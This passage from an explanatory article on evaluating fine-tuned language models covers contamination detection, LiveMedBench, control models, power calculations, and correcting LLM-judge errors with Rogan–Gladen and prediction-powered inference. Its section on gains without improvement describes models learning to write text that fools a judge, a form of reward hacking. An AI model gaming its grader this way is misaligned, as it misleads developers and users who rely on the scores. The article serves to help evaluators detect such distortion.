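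Liang and colleagues treat a question with new numbers as a leaked variant, while Lan and colleagues treat it as a clean comparison. Comparing a model's results on the original and renumbered versions can reveal a remembered answer, but it would miss the leak if the model had learned the method from leaked questions, because the model would then do well on both.

A benchmark's author can also plant distinctive phrases or ideas in the test and later check whether a model has learned them. In *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), this approach had an AUC of 0.90, which fell to 0.86 when all the text was paraphrased. It only works if the author plants the markers before publishing the test.

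### Why reasoning training hides the evidence

Wang and colleagues tested ten contamination detectors on models before and after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning on test questions, the best detector had an AUC of 0.89, and a simple likelihood test had 0.75. A short run of reinforcement learning with GRPO on clean questions lowered these to 0.80 and 0.61. More training lowered them further, and after 156 steps the simple tests performed close to chance.

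The model still benefited from training on the test questions, scoring 45.6% on average, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same two stages of training without them. Most detectors rely on a difference in the model's confidence between leaked and unseen questions, but GRPO had made the model almost as confident on unseen questions as on leaked ones.

The researchers trace much of this to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. When they removed clipping, the likelihood test's AUC fell by 0.02 instead of 0.14. Developers are unlikely to remove clipping just to help auditors, since it keeps training stable.

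Detection was even harder when the leak happened in the final stage of training. The researchers took four models that were already good at reasoning and fine-tuned them on test questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but the detector that had reached 0.89 now ranged from 0.52 to 0.66 across the four models. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, as in the MuSR experiment. Some of the tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so results for single tests are noisy, but every detector's average was low.

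A negative result from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model wasn't trained on test material. The developer's fine-tuning records are much better evidence.

### Four ways to protect a test

Keeping a test private prevents others from training on it, but also from finding faulty criteria. Testing a commercial model also sends the questions to its provider. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) describes a careful set-up in which the author kept the questions on one machine, used services that had agreed not to collect data, and avoided generating questions with models related to those under test. Finding no effect would count only as "no distortion large enough to detect at this size". The developer can still make a private test less informative by repeatedly using it to choose between models.

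Questions written after a model's training data was collected can't be in that data word for word, but they may closely resemble older questions. Models trained after the questions appeared may also have them in their training data.

Generated variants are easy to produce, and they work well where a program can calculate the new answer. In law and medicine, changing one fact may require a new rubric. If the tenant's lease asked for 30 days' notice instead of 60, her notice would end on 31 March and she would owe nothing for April. A model that had memorised the original answer would fail, but an expert would have to rewrite the conclusion and the date criterion. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds that variants keep the medical content of the original cases, even if it is outdated, and may introduce the biases of the model that wrote them.

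Commissioning new questions from experts gives the most control over what the test covers. But it is expensive (PRBench used 182 professionals), and the questions can leak into training data once they are published. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which would make old and new scores difficult to compare.

### LiveMedBench

LiveMedBench collects new medical cases every week from four online communities where verified doctors answer questions in English or Chinese. It had 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria at publication, with the oldest cases from January 2023. Three model-based steps turn each discussion into a test case:

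1. One model extracts the patient's account, the main question and the doctor's advice.
2. A stronger model checks that the question is clinical, that the account contains more than half the information needed to answer it, and that the medical literature doesn't contradict the advice.
3. Another check discards the case if any detail is missing from the original discussion.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, then turns the doctor's advice into about six weighted criteria, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers against them. Two physicians reviewed 50 cases and approved 91% and 96% of the criteria. GPT-4.1's grades agreed with the physicians' at a macro-F1 of 0.76, while the two physicians agreed with each other at 0.89.

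GPT-5.2 came first among 38 models with 39.2%, ahead of Grok 4.1 with 28.3%. A GPT model did the grading, and scoring its own family higher might explain part of the lead. A large bonus for every GPT model is unlikely, though, because GPT-4.1 itself scored only 13.8%, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 17.0%.

Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on all cases with its score on cases posted after its training data ended, or after its release if that date was unknown. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on the later cases, by at most 3.99 points. The comparison understates any real difference because the full set includes the later cases, but the 32 drops aren't independent evidence because many of the models were tested on the same new cases.

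The researchers attribute the drops to contamination and outdated knowledge. To try to separate the two causes, they tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without a system that retrieves medical literature.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
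| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

Retrieval recovered most of the loss for four of the six models and about half for GPT-OSS-120B, but little for GPT-5.2. Medical literature wouldn't substitute for memorized forum posts, so the recovery suggests that missing knowledge explains more of the drop than leaked cases do. This is uncertain because the researchers don't report scores with retrieval on the older cases. If retrieval helped just as much on those cases, the gap between old and new cases would remain.

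The newer cases may also be harder. The mix of specialties, languages and websites can change from month to month, and rubrics based on longer or more unusual advice from doctors are harder to satisfy. The main comparison does not control for difficulty. A useful check would be whether models trained after the new cases appeared also score lower on them. If they do, difficulty probably explains part of the drop, though leaked copies could raise those models' scores and hide the effect of difficulty.

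## How to estimate the gain from fine-tuning

A model's score can rise after fine-tuning because test questions leaked into the training data, because the judge scores the new style higher, or because one training run happened to go well. A single study can check for all three. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 worked answers about housing law, all written by a larger model, and wants to know how much better the fine-tuned model answers tenants' questions. A clinical study would follow the same plan, with guidelines and case reports instead of leases and tribunal decisions.

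The study compares the original model, the fine-tuned model and a control model, which the developer trains on answers in the same style but about other subjects. All three answer 500 new questions. One judge grades every answer, and housing lawyers also grade the answers to 100 of the questions.

### Fixing the test in advance

The developer freezes the training data before anyone writes a test question. As with the dated tests described earlier, this prevents the training data from containing exact copies of the questions, but the content can still overlap. The developer therefore sets aside 100 leases and decisions before training, removes any training text that quotes or summarises them, and asks lawyers to write five questions about each.

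The lawyers finish the rubrics before they see any model's answers, so they can't fit the criteria to the fine-tuned model's habits. The developer also records the judge's exact version, the grading prompt, the scoring formula and the main comparison. The judge comes from a different family than the model that wrote the training answers, because of preference leakage. It must also be different from any judge whose scores were used as the reward in training.

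Any adjustments to the grading prompt have to use answers other than the expert-labelled ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares adjusting the judge on the expert-labelled answers to p-hacking. The judge then fits those answers, so its errors look smaller on them than they are on other answers.

A null test can catch faults in the procedure before the real comparison. The original model answers every question twice, and the developer analyses the second set as if it came from a fine-tuned model. The measured gain should be close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a test and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none.

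### A control model with the same style

The way reasoning is written in the training data can change a fine-tuned model's score a lot, even when the questions and final answers stay the same. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Polish models on mathematics, programming and science problems. They made four versions of the data, which differed only in how the reasoning was written. The table shows accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

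| Reasoning in the training data | 11-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.4% | 31.6% |
| Detailed | 67.1% | 37.4% |
| Detailed, then padded | 70.1% | 30.9% |
| Summarised | 52.9% | 35.2% |
| Childlike | 49.7% | 30.5% |

The judge in this study checked only the final answer against a reference answer, and it agreed with a blinded human on 95 of 100 verdicts. The differences therefore mostly reflect how often the models were right, rather than stylistic bias in the judge. However, the childlike version also made some calculations less clear, so style was not the only thing that varied.

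Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of work on mathematical reasoning, report that a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect that other researchers did not see in Llama or OLMo. An evaluator who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original would wrongly attribute that gain to the training content.

For the housing-law study, the larger model writes 20,000 control answers about subjects such as travel bookings and appliance repair. These match the housing answers in layout, average length and use of step-by-step explanations, and the developer uses the same training settings. A control trained on these subjects can't separate knowledge of housing law from general practice at legal problems. That would take a control trained on another area of law, such as employment law.

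### How many questions

Because all the models answer the same questions, the developer can subtract one model's score from another's on each question and analyse the differences. This pairing reduces error because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction "free". If two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gain.

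For independent questions, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gain the study should be able to detect and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. For a gain of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25, $n$ is 7.85 × 0.0625/0.0025, or about 196 questions. The 0.25 is an assumption that a small pilot can check. At 0.35, the study would need about 385.

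Five questions about the same lease aren't independent, because a model that misreads the lease may get several of them wrong. If each source has $m$ questions and the differences for questions from the same source have correlation $\rho$, the required number of questions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five questions per source and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the study needs about 353 questions. The adjustment can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

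Having each model answer every question several times also helps if its answers vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers vary less, since that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

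### How many training runs

Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), four runs of one method scored 69.9%, 66.5%, 67.0% and 66.5% on trivia questions, a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A developer who had stopped after the 69.9% run would have overstated the method's average by more than two points. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

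More questions don't reduce this variation. If $R$ runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, the variance of the average gain is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\sigma_d^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}$$

The table shows how many questions the study needs to detect a 5-point gain over the original model, with the same assumptions as before.

| Training runs | Questions if runs vary by 0.9 points | Questions if runs vary by 1.6 points |
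|---|---|---|
| 1 | 474 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 386 | 482 |
| 5 | 372 | 421 |

Two more training runs can therefore replace more than 1,300 questions. This is why the housing-law study uses three runs and 500 questions. The figures are optimistic because they treat the variation between runs as known, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. They also come from accuracy tests, and rubric scores may vary more or less than accuracy does.

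A developer with one run of each model can still check whether the difference between them is larger than runs would usually differ by chance. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses a threshold of 2.77 standard deviations for two trained systems, which is 4.4 points if the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 points. The threshold for comparing a trained system with the original model is 1.96 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, because the original model doesn't vary between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also says that a single seed can't support a claimed gain of 2 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation from training was about twice as large as the sampling variation that most papers report.

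### A gain with no improvement

A large study can still measure the wrong thing very precisely. Suppose the original model's answers truly meet 55.4% of the criteria, and the judge has the error rates that Zhu measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, a false-accept rate of 10.4% and a false-reject rate of 0.1%. If $\theta$ is the true share of criteria met, $a$ the false-accept rate and $r$ the false-reject rate, the judge reports

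$$p = \theta(1-r) + (1-\theta)a$$

which is 0.554 × 0.999 + 0.446 × 0.104, or 60.0%. Now suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to write sentences that resemble the required content without supplying it. The answers meet no more criteria than before, but the judge's false-accept rate on them rises to 20%.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria truly met | 55.4% | 55.4% |
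| Judge's false-accept rate | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Judge's false-reject rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Criteria the judge marks as met | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| Kappa between judge and experts | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The judge's scores show a gain of 4.3 points when the model hasn't improved. Adding questions would only narrow the interval around 4.3. A reader couldn't detect this error from the kappas, since both are well above what most judges achieve. In one of Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no verdicts, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time when there was none, compared with 5% for a valid test.

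The 20% figure is invented, but models trained on a judge's scores have learned to exploit that judge in this way. Supervised fine-tuning could have a similar effect if the training answers sound more authoritative than the original model's.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

If the developer knows the two error rates, the formula for $p$ can be solved for the true share:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - a}{1 - a - r}$$

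Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The original model's corrected score is (0.600 − 0.104)/0.895, or 55.4%. The fine-tuned model's corrected score, using its own false-accept rate, is (0.643 − 0.200)/0.799, also 55.4%.

Measuring the error rates once, on the original model's answers, and using them for both models takes less work, but in this example it makes the result worse. The fine-tuned model's corrected share becomes (0.643 − 0.104)/0.895, or 60.2%, and the false gain grows from 4.3 to 4.8 points because the correction divides the judge's error by 0.895. With a weaker judge, the divisor is smaller and the false gain grows more.

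*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real answers. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, which have known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
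| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind and the shared correction put it much further behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a researcher would have confidently chosen the wrong model. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method explained below, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. No correction can make up for Mistral Large's poor ability to distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

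These two models were unrelated. The judge may make more similar errors when it scores a model and its fine-tuned version, but the developer can't know this without checking its scores for both. The study therefore needs expert labels for both models and the control.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers and the unlabelled ones. It doesn't require both sets to have the same share of met criteria, so a developer can label extra unmet criteria to measure the false-accept rate more precisely. Lee and colleagues see this as its main advantage. But the correction needs a fair number of labels for both met and unmet criteria. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

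### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average score on many answers and adjusts it by the average gap between judge and expert scores on a labelled sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific data such as protein structures. It suits rubric grading because it works on weighted scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

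For each question, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two models' scores according to the judge, and $e_i$ the same difference according to the experts. The estimated gain is

$$\hat G = \bar e_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar d_{\text{other}} - \bar d_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

In the original method, $\lambda$ is 1. *PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ from the data, so that a judge that predicts the experts' scores poorly has little influence. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the experts' scores.

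Suppose the judge's scores rise by 4.3 points on the 400 unlabelled questions and by 4.7 points on the 100 labelled ones, while the experts' scores on the labelled questions rise by only 0.6. If the judge's and experts' per-question differences each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and correlate at 0.8, the best $\lambda$ is 0.64.

| Method | Estimated gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all 500 questions | 4.4 | ± 2.2 |
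| Experts alone, 100 questions | 0.6 | ± 4.9 |
| PPI | 0.2 | ± 4.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.3 | ± 3.4 |

For simplicity, the margins ignore shared sources and variation between training runs. Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value. The PPI++ interval runs from about −3 to +4 points, so the study has neither shown an improvement nor ruled one out. If the developer had decided in advance to count any change within 2 points as no difference, the whole interval would have to lie between −2 and +2 to support a finding of no difference.

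PPI requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of the test, and the judge to be fixed without using their labels. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled answers and the rest, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Random sampling avoids this bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI is also more precise with random sampling. PPI++ is the better choice for a study that can choose its labelled questions at random.

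The housing lawyers grade one randomly chosen question from each of the 100 sources. For each question, they grade one answer from each of the three models. The trained models' answers come from a randomly chosen run. The lawyers see the answers in random order, without the models' names or the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which probably made the human labels agree with it more often.

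### How much the judge adds to the experts

Arawjo gives a formula for the number of expert-labelled questions that would be equally informative without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled questions, $N$ is the total number of questions and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and experts' scores. For a paired comparison, $\rho$ must instead be the correlation between the judge's and experts' score differences, $d_i$ and $e_i$. This is probably lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, because the two versions of a model are often close in quality. The table applies the formula to a test of 500 questions and lists the smallest gain that each design can detect with 80% power.

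| $\rho^2$ | 100 labelled questions | 30 labelled questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | worth 205, detects 4.9 points | worth 75, detects 8.1 points |
| 0.40 | worth 147, detects 5.8 points | worth 48, detects 10.1 points |
| 0.20 | worth 119, detects 6.4 points | worth 37, detects 11.5 points |
| No judge | 100, detects 7.0 points | 30, detects 12.8 points |

Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Lee and colleagues are less optimistic about judges used with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They compared seven judges with human votes on chatbot answers, and none would have given a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was already good enough.

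### Subtracting the control model's gain

Suppose the corrected scores in a more successful study are 0.52 for the original model, 0.56 for the control and 0.61 for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on housing law raised the score by 9 points, and training on the same style with other content raised it by 4. The remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of the housing-law content:

$$(S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{original}}) - (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{original}}) = S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{control}}$$

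The original model's score cancels out, so the developer can calculate the remainder as the difference between the fine-tuned and control models' scores on each question. Both models' scores vary between training runs, which doubles the variance from training. With 500 questions, three runs of each model and scores that vary by 1.6 points between runs, the smallest detectable remainder is about 5.6 points, before allowing for the correction of judge error.

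The remainder includes everything the model learned from the housing-law answers. It may have learned rules of housing law, a better way of applying rules to facts, or just which points a housing lawyer expects to see. Because the test uses unseen leases and decisions, the remainder can't come from remembering those documents, but it could still come from general legal knowledge. The developer could add questions that state all the relevant law in the prompt. A gain on those would be better evidence of improved reasoning, because the model wouldn't need to know the rules already.

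Subtraction also assumes that the effects of style and content add up, which may not be true if a step-by-step layout helps only a model that knows the steps. Training on appliance repair could also make the control worse at law. The remainder would then be larger than the total gain and overstate the value of the housing-law content. The developer should therefore publish all three scores. The control's 4 points may also be a real benefit to tenants if the style makes answers clearer or helps the model avoid mistakes.

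### When the answers get longer

A judge's preference for longer answers can hide a real gain or create a false one. In a simulated example by Arawjo, new instructions make an assistant's feedback shorter and improve its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. Because the judge rewards length, its scores show a change of −0.08. The judge's absolute agreement with human labels, measured by intraclass correlation, is 0.83, which would normally reassure a researcher.

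Expert labels for both models correct this bias even if the developer doesn't know that length causes it, but they can't correct a preference for longer answers that the experts share. The control helps with a shared preference only if its answers are as long as the fine-tuned model's, so the developer has to compare the lengths.

Statistically adjusting for length can penalise useful reasoning, so the adjusted gain is risky as the main result. A safer approach is to report the unadjusted gain first, then repeat the comparison with every model limited to, say, 300 words. If the gain disappears under the limit, the developer can read the answers to see whether the limit removed useful reasoning or only padding.

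### Checks that don't use the rubric

Correcting the judge's errors doesn't fix a poor rubric, so the lawyers also compare pairs of answers without the rubric and choose the one they would rather give a tenant. The most useful pairs come from the fine-tuned model and the control, because their similar style makes it harder to guess which model wrote each answer. If the lawyers prefer the fine-tuned model's answer in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so 100 pairs can confirm only a fairly clear preference.

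The last check is a test with fixed answers that neither the judge nor the rubric's writers influence. In housing law, the questions could cover the date a notice ends or the amount of rent due, which a program can check. In medicine, evaluators could compare the model's diagnosis with one that later tests confirmed.

Such tests need more questions than one might expect. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the per-question differences between their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and a 200-question test can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more. An unchanged exam score is therefore weak evidence against a 5-point gain. A clear fall, such as the drop on MedQA after fine-tuning raised a model's HealthBench score, is more informative.

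### What to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for documenting an LLM judge, divided among five cards. The questions come from research on measurement, text generation and machine learning, and the paper illustrates them with examples from summarisation, safety training and data labelling. The table applies the cards to the housing-law study.

| Card | What the developer reports |
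|---|---|
| Context | Who will use the advice, which country's law applies, where the leases and decisions came from |
| Evaluation criteria | What the score is meant to measure, who wrote and checked the rubrics, what they leave out |
| Prototyping | Which judges and prompts the developer tried, on which answers, and why the search stopped |
| Pipeline | The judge's exact version, access date, settings, full prompt, cost and scoring formula |
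| Evaluation | Agreement with the lawyers, results by type of criterion, limitations, harm that a wrong result could cause |

The prototyping card is easy to overlook, but it matters because a developer could try ten judges, keep the one that showed the largest gain, and still mislead readers while describing that judge perfectly.

Under Fiedler's checklist, researchers report both of the judge's error rates for each model in a comparison, with intervals, and the difference between models in how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Arawjo adds that they should report how they chose the labelled items, how many labels they have and which correction they used. LLJ Cards document one judge, so they don't specifically require its error rates for each model.

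A report on a fine-tuning study should also give the score of every training run, the length of each model's answers, and the sources of variation that the interval covers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### With a small budget

Expert labels for both models matter most, because without them the developer can't tell a better model from a more misleading one. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items for each model and reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. With 30 labelled questions, the developer can detect only gains of 8 points or more, but can also find out if the judge is much more lenient toward one model's answers.

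New questions from unseen documents come next. Choosing a judge from an unrelated model family, fixing its version and writing down the main comparison cost almost nothing. A control model and extra training runs use computing time but little expert time, so they are usually cheaper than more labels when the model is small. If training a control is too expensive, the developer can instruct the original model to copy the fine-tuned model's layout and length. This weaker control shows how much of the gain a prompt can reproduce, but it misses any general effect of training.

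The developer can save money by having one lawyer grade most answers and a second check a sample, and by using one good LLM judge instead of a panel. If there is no money for expert labels, a fixed-answer test is better evidence of a gain than a rubric score, which would show only a change in how often one LLM judge marks criteria as met.
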